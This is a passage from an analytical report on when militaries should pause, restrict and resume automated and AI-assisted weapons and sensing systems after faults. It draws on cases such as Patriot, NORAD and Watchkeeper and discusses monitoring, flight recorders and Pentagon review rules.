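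In a letter to the department, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortens testing or weakens human judgment. A GAO survey bears on whether the existing duties are working. It covered officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and those on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring, officials may miss faults that would justify pausing a system.

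### When to pause and when to resume

Whether to pause depends mainly on how much is known about the fault and how much protection would be lost.

| Situation | Sensible order |
|---|---|
| Cause unknown, little protection at stake (Watchkeeper, the border lasers) | Stop every unit that shares the software or procedure |
| Cause unknown, protection vital (NORAD, Patriot under missile attack) | Keep running, but require separate evidence before anyone acts on an output |
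| Fault confined to one target category, place or running time | Disable that part everywhere |
| Fault in one unit's settings (the Tor near Tehran) | Stop that unit and check the same setting on all the others |

The second row is the hardest to carry out because it requires separate evidence. NORAD's command posts had direct lines to the sensors, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no separate evidence. The better order for that battery was probably to disable the anti-radiation category until its communications equipment arrived. A commander can also change the order as the threat changes, pausing during a quiet week and resuming when missile attacks begin.

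A period without accidents is poor evidence that a system is safe to use again. The Army would have needed about 61,000 consecutive friendly flights without a wrong shootdown to show with 95% confidence that a repair had brought Patriot's error rate below its 2003 level of one wrong shootdown per 20,500 friendly flights. That is one and a half times the number of friendly flights in the entire war.

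Recreating the failure is much faster. In 2020 Canada paused its Cyclone naval helicopters after a crash. Investigators used data, mainly from the flight recorder, to reproduce the conditions in a simulator, and the air force made sure crews understood how to avoid or escape them. It then lifted the pause while the full investigation continued, according to Defence Online (2020). An equivalent test for the Tornado would have been to fly a jet along the same approach with its transponder off, past a battery with its launchers disabled. The test would have been run before and after narrowing the missile criteria.

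Pausing, restricting or repairing a system after a failure depends on a record of what happened, which investigators lacked at Dhahran and apparently in White's case too. Such a system should therefore be used only if it has a working recorder.

If engineers can't reproduce a fault, they can still add a check that catches the error whatever its cause. NORAD never got the suspected chip to fail again in tests, but it could resume operation with some confidence because new programs compared each outgoing message with the original data.

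Commanders can't usually wait for the final inquiry. The reports on the first two Watchkeeper crashes took 22 and 13 months. The report on the March 2017 crash, by the Defence Safety Authority (2019), took two years, although its investigators had orders to check for similarities with the earlier losses and not to reinvestigate known problems. A fleet grounded until each report came out would hardly have flown. Commanders can more realistically resume operations on early evidence, with restrictions and an end date, so that the permission lapses unless someone renews it. An end date might have shortened NORAD's long wait for new computers.

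Hegseth's memo provides for time-limited approvals of counter-drone systems, but it also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. After a crew shoots down a friendly drone, people know more about the danger, but the laser and its purpose are the same. Unless the Pentagon counts that new knowledge as a material change, the rule could block another review even though the shootdown has shown the need for one.
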